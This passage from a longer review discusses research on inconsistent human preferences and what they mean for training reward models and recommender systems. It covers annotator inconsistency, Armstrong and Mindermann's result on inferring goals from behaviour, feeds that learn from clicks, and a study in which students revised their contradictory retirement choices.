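| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though it may not be fully formed | Train on it, and preserve disagreement between people |

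To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether an annotator gives the same answer when a question is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its options in a different order, and whether she takes similar positions on different items about the same value. Two annotators can pass these checks and still be answering different questions, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

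The researchers applied some of these tests to two existing datasets. One of them, PRISM, contains people's ratings of AI responses in conversation. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same annotator, the researchers found 136 (20%) whose scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In a robustness check on almost 44,000 pairs, the figure was 55%, so the true frequency is uncertain. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses, and 44 of those also came from the same model.

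Ghafouri and colleagues classified these 44 cases by hand. They attributed 25 (57%) to non-attitudes. For example, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello", a greeting with an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, including a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person rated 87 and then 54. The same person might find that answer balanced one day and evasive the next. Four cases (9%) were artifacts. In one, an annotator gave 1 point to a response that merely repeated the user's question and later gave 47 to an identical response. The last case involved a political statement, and the researchers thought the annotator had a real but unsettled view.

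Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 about subjective questions, contested values or creative tasks. They take this pattern as support for their categories, but the support is weak because they classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same. They also selected only inconsistent cases, so the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

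In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to comply with various requests. The researchers examined seven pairs of similar requests, three of which they judged to be equivalent in meaning. In those three pairs, an annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In each of the other four pairs, one request was worse by the researchers' criteria, such as more graphic cruelty or a younger target, but annotators rated it less harmful by more than 15 points 7.9% of the time.

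Wording sometimes pushed ratings in one direction, as with the two reactor requests, whose average ratings differed by 15 points. In other cases, individual differences mostly cancelled out. Two equivalent questions about security research had almost the same average, although 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. Averaging over many people removes differences that cancel out, but it doesn't remove a shift in one direction.

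### Noise or mixed views

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of the requests, and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100.

The 13 points are the gap in harm ratings between the more consistent half of the annotators, who gave higher ratings, and the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, removing one moves the overall average by about 6.6 points. The researchers estimated the flips by simulating panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and panels from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some of these changes may be due to small panels splitting differently on close cases, and a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many.

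It is also unclear whether this filter removes noise, because here the researchers measured consistency across different requests on the same theme, not by asking the same question twice. They sorted the requests into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and divided the variation in each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variation in her ratings of random sets of requests. A low ratio means that she gives similar ratings to requests on the same theme.

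But requests on the same theme can deserve different ratings. In their wording test, Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate a question about self-injury as less harmful if the user says she wants to avoid the risks. The ratings of an annotator who does this will vary more than those of one who gives every question about self-injury a 95. The filter may therefore remove annotators who judge case by case rather than by topic. This could also explain why the annotators classified as consistent gave higher harm ratings.

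Noise could produce the same pattern. Careless ratings tend to drift toward the middle of the scale, which would lower an inattentive annotator's average if most of the requests are harmful. Repeating identical requests would help identify careless annotators, because someone who judges case by case should give roughly the same rating each time. However, people with mixed views would also fail that test. The annotator who gave the Kanye West answer 87 and then 54 may care about both balance and candour. Removing her leaves a panel of people who don't feel that conflict, and the reward model then learns a firmer preference than she had.

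Removing annotators may be the wrong remedy. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variation in the ratio as differences between annotators (0.036 against 0.008), and demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of it. The same person can be consistent on one subject and inconsistent on another. This is a reason to review particular questions instead, which the researchers also recommend. They estimate that repeating about 5% of the items would add roughly 5% to the cost of a dataset, and they leave open whether any of this filtering improves the reward model.

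Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a noise model can learn constructed preferences. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A that the model can learn. But they argue that better noise models would not remove the need for sorting, because a rating from someone with no view contains no weak preference to learn, and a noise model handles both cases in the same way.

### Imposing consistency on purpose

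In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) recommend relying less on observed choices and more on prescriptive alignment, in which designers state in advance the axioms an AI must follow. They argue that people are good at recognising sensible axioms but bad at acting on them. Many people accept transitivity as a principle but violate it anyway, especially when there are many options or the situation keeps changing. An AI that learns from such choices would copy a person's failure to keep track instead of serving their interests.

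Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews lend this some support, since most of the students changed an answer when pressed. Rodemann and colleagues add that anyone can inspect and criticise a stated axiom, whereas a bias that a model learns from human data is hard to separate from everything else it has learned.

They also cite an experiment that compared two methods of generating text from the same language model. The first method scored higher on similarity to human writing, and the second scored higher on a measure of coherence and variety that the designers had specified. Human judges found the second method's text more coherent, by 66% to 34%. So imitating what people do can differ from giving them what they want. But the experiment used people's observed judgments to decide which method was better, so it doesn't show that designers can do without those judgments.

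Rodemann and colleagues recommend collecting preferences with a procedure that makes cycles impossible. After each answer, a program infers which other preferences follow by transitivity from the answers so far, and it never asks about those pairs. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the program records that she prefers A to C without asking her.

If a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the program's ranking depends on the order of its questions. If it first asks her to compare A with B and B with C, it infers that she prefers A to C and returns A-B-C. Starting with B against C and C against A gives B-C-A, and starting with C against A and A against B gives C-A-B. Each ranking contradicts the preference the program didn't ask about, and neither she nor the designer learns that her preferences conflict.

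Accepting transitivity as an ideal does not solve this, because all three rankings satisfy it. Rodemann and colleagues suggest recording signs of how strongly people feel while they answer, as one way to add information. Xing's analysis of a dataset of perceptual judgments is somewhat encouraging, because response times showed how large a difference was when single choices did not. A designer would still have to assume that quick answers should be kept.

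The choice of axioms is also open to dispute. An and Du ask who gets to choose them and how others could contest that choice. In a summary of follow-up work, niplav (2023) explains that the standard axioms were a convenient starting point, not an endorsed ideal of rationality. The follow-up work compares two repair methods on seven criteria, two of which turn out to be incompatible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' doubts about whether rational agents need global coherence also apply to the choice of axioms.

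The procedure does reduce the number of questions a person has to answer. Ten options form 45 pairs, and in the best case nine answers are enough to rank them all. But only the 36 skipped questions could have revealed a contradiction. A designer who accepts transitivity can still ask a few of them to check whether the person's preferences contain a cycle before removing it.

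## Recommendation feeds and inferring what people want from what they click

People who compare responses for a reward model know they are being asked for their judgment. Video and news feeds learn mostly from what people do without being asked, such as which items they open and how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a feed to a party host. When a guest eats nearly all the potato chips in front of her, the host refills the bowl. He may be right that she loves chips, but she may also be hoping he will move the bowl away, and the number of chips she ate is consistent with both.

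Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a platform that cares only about its users' welfare, unlike the companies that profit from attention and are often blamed for the faults of feeds. The platform can observe only its users' behaviour, and it still goes wrong if it assumes that their choices show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference.

### When longer sessions mean less benefit

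In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user watches one item after another. Her reflective side, system 2, gets an average value *v* from each item for as long as she wants to be there. For each item she watches, she gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. Her impulsive side, system 1, reacts only to the item she has just seen. With probability *p*, that item makes her move on to the next one without considering whether to stop. They call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

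A session then has two phases. The first lasts until she has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each of them brings her a net benefit of *v* − *W*. In the second phase she gets nothing from the items but keeps watching while they hook her. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W*. Putting the phases together:

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

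average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Her reflective side foresees all this, so she stays away altogether if the net benefit of a visit would be negative. Here are some invented cases with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interests her for longer | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
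| Much more moreish | 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 | 0 |

A platform that sees a user's sessions grow from two items to three cannot tell whether its changes have helped or harmed her. If it keeps making the content more moreish, her sessions grow to six items, at which point a visit is worth nothing to her. If the content becomes any more moreish, she quits abruptly, after what looked like steadily growing enthusiasm.

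Recording every session in detail would not solve this. In the model, *p* and *q* affect session length in the same way, so swapping their values leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. Sessions average four items whether *q* is 2/3 and *p* is 1/2 or *q* is 1/2 and *p* is 2/3, but the user gains 5 per session in the first case and 2 in the second.

Moreish content isn't always bad for her, because an item that hooks her may also be more valuable. Maximising engagement can also serve her badly when nothing is moreish. If she wants to know how to pair her AirPods with her phone, one clear video is best for her, but a series of poor ones will keep her watching for longer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for her than the best available only if it is more moreish, or if it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item. If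 all the available content is about equally valuable and none of it is very moreish, maximising engagement does little harm.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out which situation it is in. It could survey users about their satisfaction, count how many people stop visiting, or insert a break into the feed. Someone who still wants to watch will carry on after the break, so if many people leave, the content is probably moreish. This inference relies on an assumption about how breaks affect people, and they acknowledge that behavioural data alone cannot establish it.

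Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective side's preferences are the person's actual preferences and that the impulsive side's are an obstacle to them. This is plausible for someone who is still watching videos at two in the morning, but less so for someone who plans every hour of her day and enjoys herself only when she forgets the plan. If the platform also counted the impulsive side's enjoyment as a benefit, it might choose different content for her from the same clicks.

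### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is much more general. They treat a person's behaviour as the joint product of a goal and a planner. The goal is a reward function, *R*, which scores every action in every situation. The planner turns the goal into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, carelessness and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations of goal and planner produce the same behaviour. The guest at the party fits at least three:

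| Planner | Goal | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best action | *R*: eat chips | Refill the bowl |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst action | −*R*: avoid chips | Take the bowl away |
| Fixed: acts this way whatever the goal | None | Nothing in particular |

The person's behaviour doesn't rule out any goal. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the behaviour, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an AI does for the person, some goal that fits her behaviour would make the AI's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

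Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, often leaves ambiguity that more data can reduce. If a person is rational, watching her in enough different environments narrows down her goal. But this doesn't work when the planner is also unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Watching her would teach this observer nothing, yet all three rows of the table remain possible. Collecting more clicks only brings a feed closer to knowing what this observer knows, which isn't enough to rule out any of the rows.

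When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and its goal. A few extra instructions turn any planner and goal into the opposite planner with the opposite goal, so the two explanations are almost equally simple. Simplicity is therefore not enough to distinguish what a person wants from what she wants to avoid. The explanation with no goal is also short, because it only has to describe the behaviour, which every other explanation has to generate too.

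They also argue that a sensible explanation is longer than these absurd ones because it has to describe the person's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what she will pay and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. If wants and biases generate human behaviour, describing them may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour, however long that description is, though the problem of opposites would remain.

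To choose between the explanations, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is a belief about which goals are likely or what counts as acting rationally that observation alone cannot provide. For example, the observer might assume that if the guest wishes the next morning that she had eaten less, then eating so much was a mistake. This favours taking the bowl away. Once the observer has made enough of these assumptions, they can work out the rest from data, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that only a few are needed.

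People constantly make these assumptions without noticing. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want his money and think from the cards that she is probably winning. Or she may be attracted to Bob, guess from his confidence that he has the better hand, and hope to flatter him by losing. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but her move fits both. A friend could find out which goal she has by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but only because the friend already assumes that Alice is reasonably good at getting what she wants.

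Nobody would build a feed on the assumption that its users are perfectly anti-rational, so the result matters more where reasonable people disagree about the planner. A man who watches football clips until midnight and then says he wasted his evening may have lost control, or he may have enjoyed himself and feel he ought to apologise for it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgments vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and when Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, people disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of which of a person's actions were mistakes therefore also reflects the observer who gives it, and the observer's own values can easily enter the inference about what that person wants.

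A feed also influences the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. The purchases would be the same whether the advertisements gave the buyers a new taste or led them to act against the tastes they had.

### Learning people's errors, or looking beyond behaviour

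One reply is that a system can learn what kinds of mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer someone's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. A more flexible method starts with a planner that makes only random errors, then adjusts it to fit a person whose errors are systematic.

These methods avoid the impossibility result by restricting which planners they consider. A program that considers only short-sightedness will never conclude that the guest is anti-rational. But the restriction is a normative assumption, and it affects the answer. Some people in Read and van Leeuwen's experiment chose healthy snacks a week ahead and unhealthy ones on the day. A program that models the change as short-sightedness can fit these choices, and it will infer that they want the healthy snack. A program that instead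 allows tastes to vary with hunger can also fit them, but it may infer that they want a healthy snack next week and chocolate now.

Surveys are another kind of evidence, but a survey answer is formally just more behaviour, and for any goal there is some planner that would produce that answer. Survey answers help only if we assume that people's reports of what they want are mostly sincere and accurate. That is easier to accept than the assumption that people want everything they click on, but it isn't always enough to show what someone wants. Two of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed about their bets stood by both of their conflicting answers, apparently sincerely.

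Armstrong later developed a more ambitious reply, a research agenda discussed in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He starts from partial preferences, which are a person's mental comparisons of two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. An AI would collect these, extend them to situations she has never considered, and combine them into a single utility function. It would use her second-order preferences separately, to change the weight of the others. The guest's wish that she cared less about chips could reduce the weight of her craving.

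This proposal uses more than behaviour, so the impossibility result does not rule it out. But it is also hard to work out what is in someone's mind. If observers could read the procedure that Alice follows, they might see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only if they knew which part of the procedure represented each. In an exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that Armstrong thought even a perfect model of the brain would not help without a function that translates it into beliefs, preferences and biases.

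Designers also have to choose the method of synthesis, including how much power second-order preferences should have. A wish for simple values is itself simple, so if it could freely change the weights given to preferences, it might keep strengthening itself. Armstrong therefore begins with a default method, chosen by the designer, that second-order preferences can modify only in certain ways. He speaks of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one, partly because the person has no finished utility function to check the result against.

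*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an imaginary agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, and raises the possibility of a cleaner way to combine them. Choosing one method over the other could add another value judgment.

### Recommending what people say they would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) measured both kinds of preference more directly, by asking people about them. In a preliminary study, 898 people saw 52 social media posts of news articles. They rated how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each article and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to, both on a 100-point scale. They also rated how likely they were to read it now or to save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict a person's actual and ideal ratings of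 ten of the articles from that person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts, and the system then recommended each of them one of the ten remaining articles. Depending on the group, this was the article the models predicted the participant would actually most want to read, the one they predicted she would ideally most want to read, or a random one. Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than random ones on every measure.

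For many participants the two models would have chosen the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 for whom they differed. The ideal recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, for example, and the actual one was more likely to suggest an article about a paternity scandal. All the ratings below are on a seven-point scale:

| | Actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
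| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The first row reflects a choice between the recommended article and a random one of the ten. It is not quite a click rate, because participants knew they would have to read something. Of those who received an ideal recommendation, 60% chose the random article, as did 48% of those who received an actual one. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so the ratings include those of people who had tried to avoid it. The difference in feeling better off did not depend on which option they had chosen.

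Some of the gains are close to what the researchers built the recommenders to produce. Someone who says she would ideally read an article probably thinks it would do her good, so unsurprisingly such articles leave people feeling better off. The ideal recommender had a smaller advantage on willingness to pay and to return, which are more independent tests. The payments were hypothetical. Participants read only one article and gave their ratings immediately, so the experiment cannot show how a year of ideal recommendations would affect them.

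The fall in clicks might be larger on a commercial platform. Khambatta and colleagues used the preliminary study to compare the two recommenders' choices for people to whom they would have given different articles. The ideal recommender's choices scored about 15 points higher on ideal ratings than the actual recommender's choices, but only about 4 points lower on actual ratings. In this setting, people gave up little of what they actually wanted to get more of what they ideally wanted. A platform with far more data and millions of items could probably find articles that tempt each person much more, so its users would have to give up more to follow their ideals.

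### Whether stated ideals are the person's own

When asked what they would ideally read, people may say personal finance because it is the respectable answer. Recommendations based on such answers would promote a social norm while being presented as what each person wants.

Khambatta and colleagues did not test this directly, but their figures offer some evidence. If everyone were repeating the same norm, the article with the highest average ideal rating would suit everyone, and personalisation would add nothing. In the preliminary study, choosing an article for each person raised the average ideal rating from 65 to 68 and the average actual rating from 52 to 59. People's ideals therefore differed, though apparently less than their actual wants did. Shared norms would produce this pattern, but so would shared interests, since almost everybody has some use for advice about money.

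An ideal can be a person's own even if she got it from other people, as most people get most of their values. Whether she would keep it if nobody else approved seems more important. A platform could look into this by asking her several questions, such as what she would want in her feed if nobody could ever see it, or which of last week's articles she is glad she read. If her answers agree, the platform has better reason to rely on them. If they conflict, someone has to decide which answer expresses what she really wants, and experiments on the "true self" examine this kind of judgment.

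The word "ideally" is also ambiguous. A woman who gets home at ten at night may say she would ideally read about pensions, meaning that she wishes she had the energy. If the feed recommends an article about pensions at that hour, she will still be too tired to read it, and she might reasonably prefer the paternity scandal.

Khambatta and colleagues propose that platforms let users adjust the algorithm's objective. A user could ask for more about retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, regardless of what she clicks on. She would then decide for herself how to weigh her ideals against her temptations, if she is willing to.

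### What it costs to steer a feed

Without such controls, a user can influence her feed only through what she opens and ignores. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead she would have to think to steer it. In his model, her reflective side decides whether to open an item, and her impulsive side decides how long she stays. The feed is designed to maximise the time users spend. Tempting items hold everyone for longer, but she gets more out of worthwhile ones. Other users really prefer the tempting items, which is a further reason to show them.

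To change what she sees, she has to turn down tempting items often enough that the feed does better by showing her worthwhile ones. This costs her something, because she would have got some value from the items she refuses. If users like her are numerous enough, even a little refusal may work. If they are too rare to shift what the feed shows by default, refusing pays only if the number of interactions she looks ahead is greater than

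*r*(worthwhile) / [*r*(worthwhile) − *r*(tempting)]

where *r* is the value to her of opening an item of each kind. If a worthwhile item is worth 10 and a tempting one 8, she has to look more than five interactions ahead. If the tempting one is worth 9.5, she has to look more than 20 ahead. A user who is less patient than this opens every tempting item, and the feed goes on serving its own objective. The required patience is greatest when the two kinds are almost equally valuable to her, though she then also loses the least on each item if she gives in.

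Shirali shows that a button for signalling disinterest would help, even if pressing it took some effort and brought no direct reward. Users who are happy with the tempting items have no reason to press it, so a press identifies those who are not. Suppose again that the items are worth 10 and 8, that tempting items hold her attention twice as long as worthwhile ones, and that the effort of pressing the button reduces her payoff by 1. She then has to look ahead 3.5 interactions instead of 5.

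These results are theoretical and assume that users know exactly how much they value each item and that the feed has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves. Someone with unsettled preferences could not carry out such a strategy.

Strategic behaviour also makes clicks harder to interpret. In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while she works but loves a singer whose songs distract her. During the day she should refuse those songs. A feed that treats each refusal as dislike could also stop playing the singer in the evening, when she wants to listen.

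### Asking a chatbot for a verdict

Chatbot developers face a similar choice when they train on people's preferences between answers. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied people who ask language models to settle personal questions, such as whether to quit a job or whether a friend's message means she is upset. They retrained four small models to offer information and considerations instead of a verdict. Then they showed 198 people pairs of answers, one from before the retraining and one from after.

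One group was asked only which answer they preferred, and they chose the less directive one 46% of the time. The other group was told to suppose that they wanted to reason about the situation themselves and develop their own interpretation, and they chose it 53% of the time.

As in the disease problem, the two figures come from different people. The shift is also modest, and the evidence for it is a little weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. Those levels match a calculation that treats every judgment as independent, although each participant judged ten pairs. The second group was also told what to aim for, so their choices indicate which answers people think are better for self-discovery, but not how many people want self-discovery when they use a chatbot.

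Another part of the research compared what people said about their AI use with what they did. Fifty-two participants let the researchers' software analyse their chat histories, which went back as far as December 2022. The most common type of personal question was one in which they asked the model to decide what they should do, but this type ranked fourth when they described their own habits beforehand. After seeing the analysis, 23 said they used AI more than they would ideally want, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and 4 said they used it less than they would want. When asked how an AI should respond to personal questions, 22 leaned toward getting help to reach their own conclusion, 6 leaned toward being told what to do, and 24 wanted an equal balance of the two.

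Training on the chat histories would therefore produce a more directive model than training on these statements. The statements have the same weakness as the ideal ratings of news articles. Cheng and colleagues took care not to suggest that relying on AI was harmful, but their charts labelled one kind of use "Tell me what to think or do", and few people would be proud to see that they do this often.

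Cheng and colleagues also had language models infer, before answering, whether the user wanted a fast answer, lasting understanding, or to work the matter out themselves. On the same set of messages, three commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic inferred a wish for a fast answer 49–58% of the time, while four small open models did so 0–8% of the time. The messages allowed both readings, and the models made different assumptions. A person who sent the same question to two of these models could get a verdict from one and a list of things to consider from the other.

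## Asking people to repair their own contradictions

A feed or a reward model resolves a person's contradictions without telling her that she has any. An adviser could instead show her the conflicting answers and ask what she wants to do about them. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tried this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* with 596 Cornell students, who made imaginary retirement investments. A pension adviser needs to know how much risk a client is willing to bear. Economists usually infer this from choices between gambles, but the researchers suspected that people's first choices contain too many mistakes to be a good guide.

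### The procedure

Each student imagined having a fixed amount to spend every year from the age of 65. At 35 she could pick a safe investment, A, or a risky one, B. If she picked B, luck would decide which of two further choices she faced at 50. These are the yearly amounts in one version of the study:

| Choice | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| At 35: A or B | A: $100,000 | B: go on to one of the choices below, with equal chances |
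| At 50, after bad luck: C or D | C: $72,000 | D: equal chances of $108,000 and $52,000 |
| At 50, after good luck: E or F | E: $150,000 | F: equal chances of $225,000 and $108,000 |

A complete plan combines these choices. In plan BDE, for example, she invests in B, gambles after bad luck and plays safe after good luck. The researchers asked about the same options in seven formats, with 37 choices in all. One format showed BDE and BDF as gambles in two stages. Another multiplied out the probabilities and showed a single draw:

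| Plan | $225,000 | $150,000 | $108,000 | $52,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDE | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| BDF | 25% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, the format should make no difference, because each plan offers the same chances of the same amounts in both formats. But 25% of students picked one of these plans in the two-stage format, and 43% picked it in the other format.

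If a student picked BDE in one format and BDF in the other, a program showed her both answers later in the session and asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices. If she said yes, both answers stood. If she said they should match, she could settle on BDE, settle on BDF, change her mind and keep both answers, or swap both. The program then showed her the result and asked her to confirm it. When her choices formed a cycle, the program asked her to rank the options, but she could tick a box to refuse. After one round for mismatched answers and one for cycles, the program went through the remaining conflicts again.

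About half the pairs that students reviewed were already consistent, so being shown a pair did not mean it was inconsistent. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and did everything again, most of them with different amounts of money. The results below are for this group.

### What the students changed

When students saw two conflicting answers, they made them match 46% of the time. They almost never changed answers that already matched (1.9%). Cycles were easier to remove, and students replaced 73% of them with a ranking. The table shows the number of conflicts between formats as a percentage of the number possible:

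| | First session, before review | After review | Second session, before review | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conflicts between formats | 22.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 8.4% |
| Two-stage against single draw | 26.1% | 10.4% | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| With and without the choice at 35 | 13.9% | 17.2% | 11.8% | 14.2% |

Students lost some of the improvement between the sessions but still began the second with fewer conflicts than the first. By the end, a third of the students had none.

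The last row is the exception, because reviewing these conflicts did not make them rarer. The row concerns an axiom that Benjamin and colleagues call the Irrelevance of Counterfactual Choices, which says that a person should make the same choice at 50 whether or not she has also had to choose between A and B. A student breaks it if she would take gamble F when she simply finds herself at that point, but not when she got there by turning down a guaranteed $100,000.

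The researchers suggest that some people may care about the option they gave up. They tested a simple theory of this kind, which predicts that people take more risks after giving up a sure thing, but found about as many shifts toward caution as toward risk. The students' explanations for this axiom weren't unusual either. When they kept a conflict of this type, 56% said the situations were different, compared with 57% for all types. They may have been defending a considered view, or the conflict may have been hard to see on the screen.

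On average, revisions moved toward the riskier plan. This seems to show that reflection made students bolder, but Benjamin and colleagues' statistical model gives another explanation. It measures risk aversion by a number γ, with the value of spending *c* equal to *c*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ). For the amounts above, someone with γ of about 1.58 is indifferent between the safe and risky options at every step. The model adds a random error to each choice, so a student picks the safer option when

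log γ + error ≥ log 1.58

The estimated γ of a typical student was about 0.67, low enough that she would always choose the risky option if she made no errors. The estimate did not change noticeably over the two sessions, but the variance of the errors fell by about 70%. According to these estimates, a typical student would pick the safer option 37% of the time at the start and 26% at the end. In the model, this drop comes entirely from her making fewer errors, because her attitude to risk stays the same. However, the model assumes that every departure from expected utility theory is an error, so its estimates can't be evidence that her safer choices were errors.

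Other contradictions may be harder to remove this way. William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Lise Vesterlund reported in 2010 that people's attitudes to gambles differed depending on whether they set prices or made choices. The gap remained even when participants could review both kinds of answer together and change them. Most of the students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed about such reversals did change an answer, but only under pressure.

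### Whether the procedure pushes people toward consistency

A student who sees her conflicting answers side by side may guess that she is supposed to fix them. For this reason, Benjamin and colleagues included consistent pairs and always let students keep a conflict. They also criticise their on-screen wording, which said that students had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another. They now recommend "and". The plans also had the same letters in every format, which was a hint that the answers should match.

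The consistent pairs show that students did not change answers just because they got questions about them from a program. These pairs are less useful for detecting a wish to look consistent, because someone with that wish would fix the conflicts and leave the matching pairs alone, as these students did. For about 1% of revisions and 3% of refusals to revise, students said when asked directly that they had given the answer they thought the experimenters wanted, but people don't always notice such influences or admit to them.

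Benjamin and colleagues also argue that the students were not revising at random, since random changes can create new conflicts and would not generally reduce the total. This argument doesn't work for three of the formats, which contain 30 of the 37 choices. Suppose a student picks BDE in the first two of these formats and BDF in the third. Changing the third answer to BDE removes the conflict, while changing the second to BDF makes it conflict with the first instead. Among these three formats, matching an answer to its neighbour can remove a conflict or move it to another pair, but it can't add one. A student who agreed that her answers should match, and tossed a coin to decide which to change, would therefore also become more consistent.

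Comparing the two sessions gives better evidence. Before review, students made the same choice in both sessions 68% of the time. After review, they did so 72% of the time, compared with about 49% expected by chance. If students had revised their choices by coin toss, there would be no reason to expect this rise, so they were probably moving toward something stable in their own attitudes, though the change is small.

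It is less clear what the students were moving toward. When they explained a revision, 46% of the time they said they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time they chose "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axioms, because they think students who gave the second had come to understand their preferences better. But taken literally, the second answer means that these students used to want something else. The procedure may have helped them construct a preference, which isn't necessarily bad but is different from correcting a mistake.

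When students declined to rank the options in a cycle, they said in 46% of cases that they did not know which option they preferred. In 15% they said they were indifferent, and in another 20% they said they felt like a man in an earlier question whose preferences among three prizes formed a cycle. Requiring all of these students to give a ranking would have made the results look better without showing what they wanted.

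Earlier experiments suggest that how an axiom is presented affects how many people accept it. Benjamin and colleagues review one by Slovic and Tversky in which participants read arguments for and against a central axiom of expected utility theory, and rated the argument against it as more convincing. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck offered people axioms as rules that would make choices for them. Participants accepted about 85% of these rules, but only about 10% of the opposite rules. When a rule they had accepted conflicted with one of their choices, they changed the choice 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time, and otherwise mostly left the conflict alone. Benjamin and colleagues point out that a simple rule can be seductive if nobody mentions the reasons for breaking it.

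By choosing the axioms, a program's designer also chooses which answers people are given reason to doubt, even if every button on the screen is neutral. A program that looks for violations of expected utility theory will ask people about those violations. A designer who thinks people should avoid choices they might bitterly regret could write a program that looks for consistent answers that expose a person to such regret, and asks whether she wants to reconsider them. The students did review some of their consistent answers, but nothing on the screen suggested a reason to change them.

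### Preference purification

The Cornell study is based on the idea that reconsidered choices are closer to what people would choose if they deliberated fully and made no errors. Asking people to reconsider is a form of preference purification, which policy economists often attempt without consulting the person.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept that this is sometimes reasonable. If two companies sell identical electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, she has made a mistake. But they argue that most of the famous contradictions are different. In one experiment, students who owned a coffee mug would typically sell it for $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. It seems irrational for ownership to make so much difference, but we can't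 tell from this which price is wrong.

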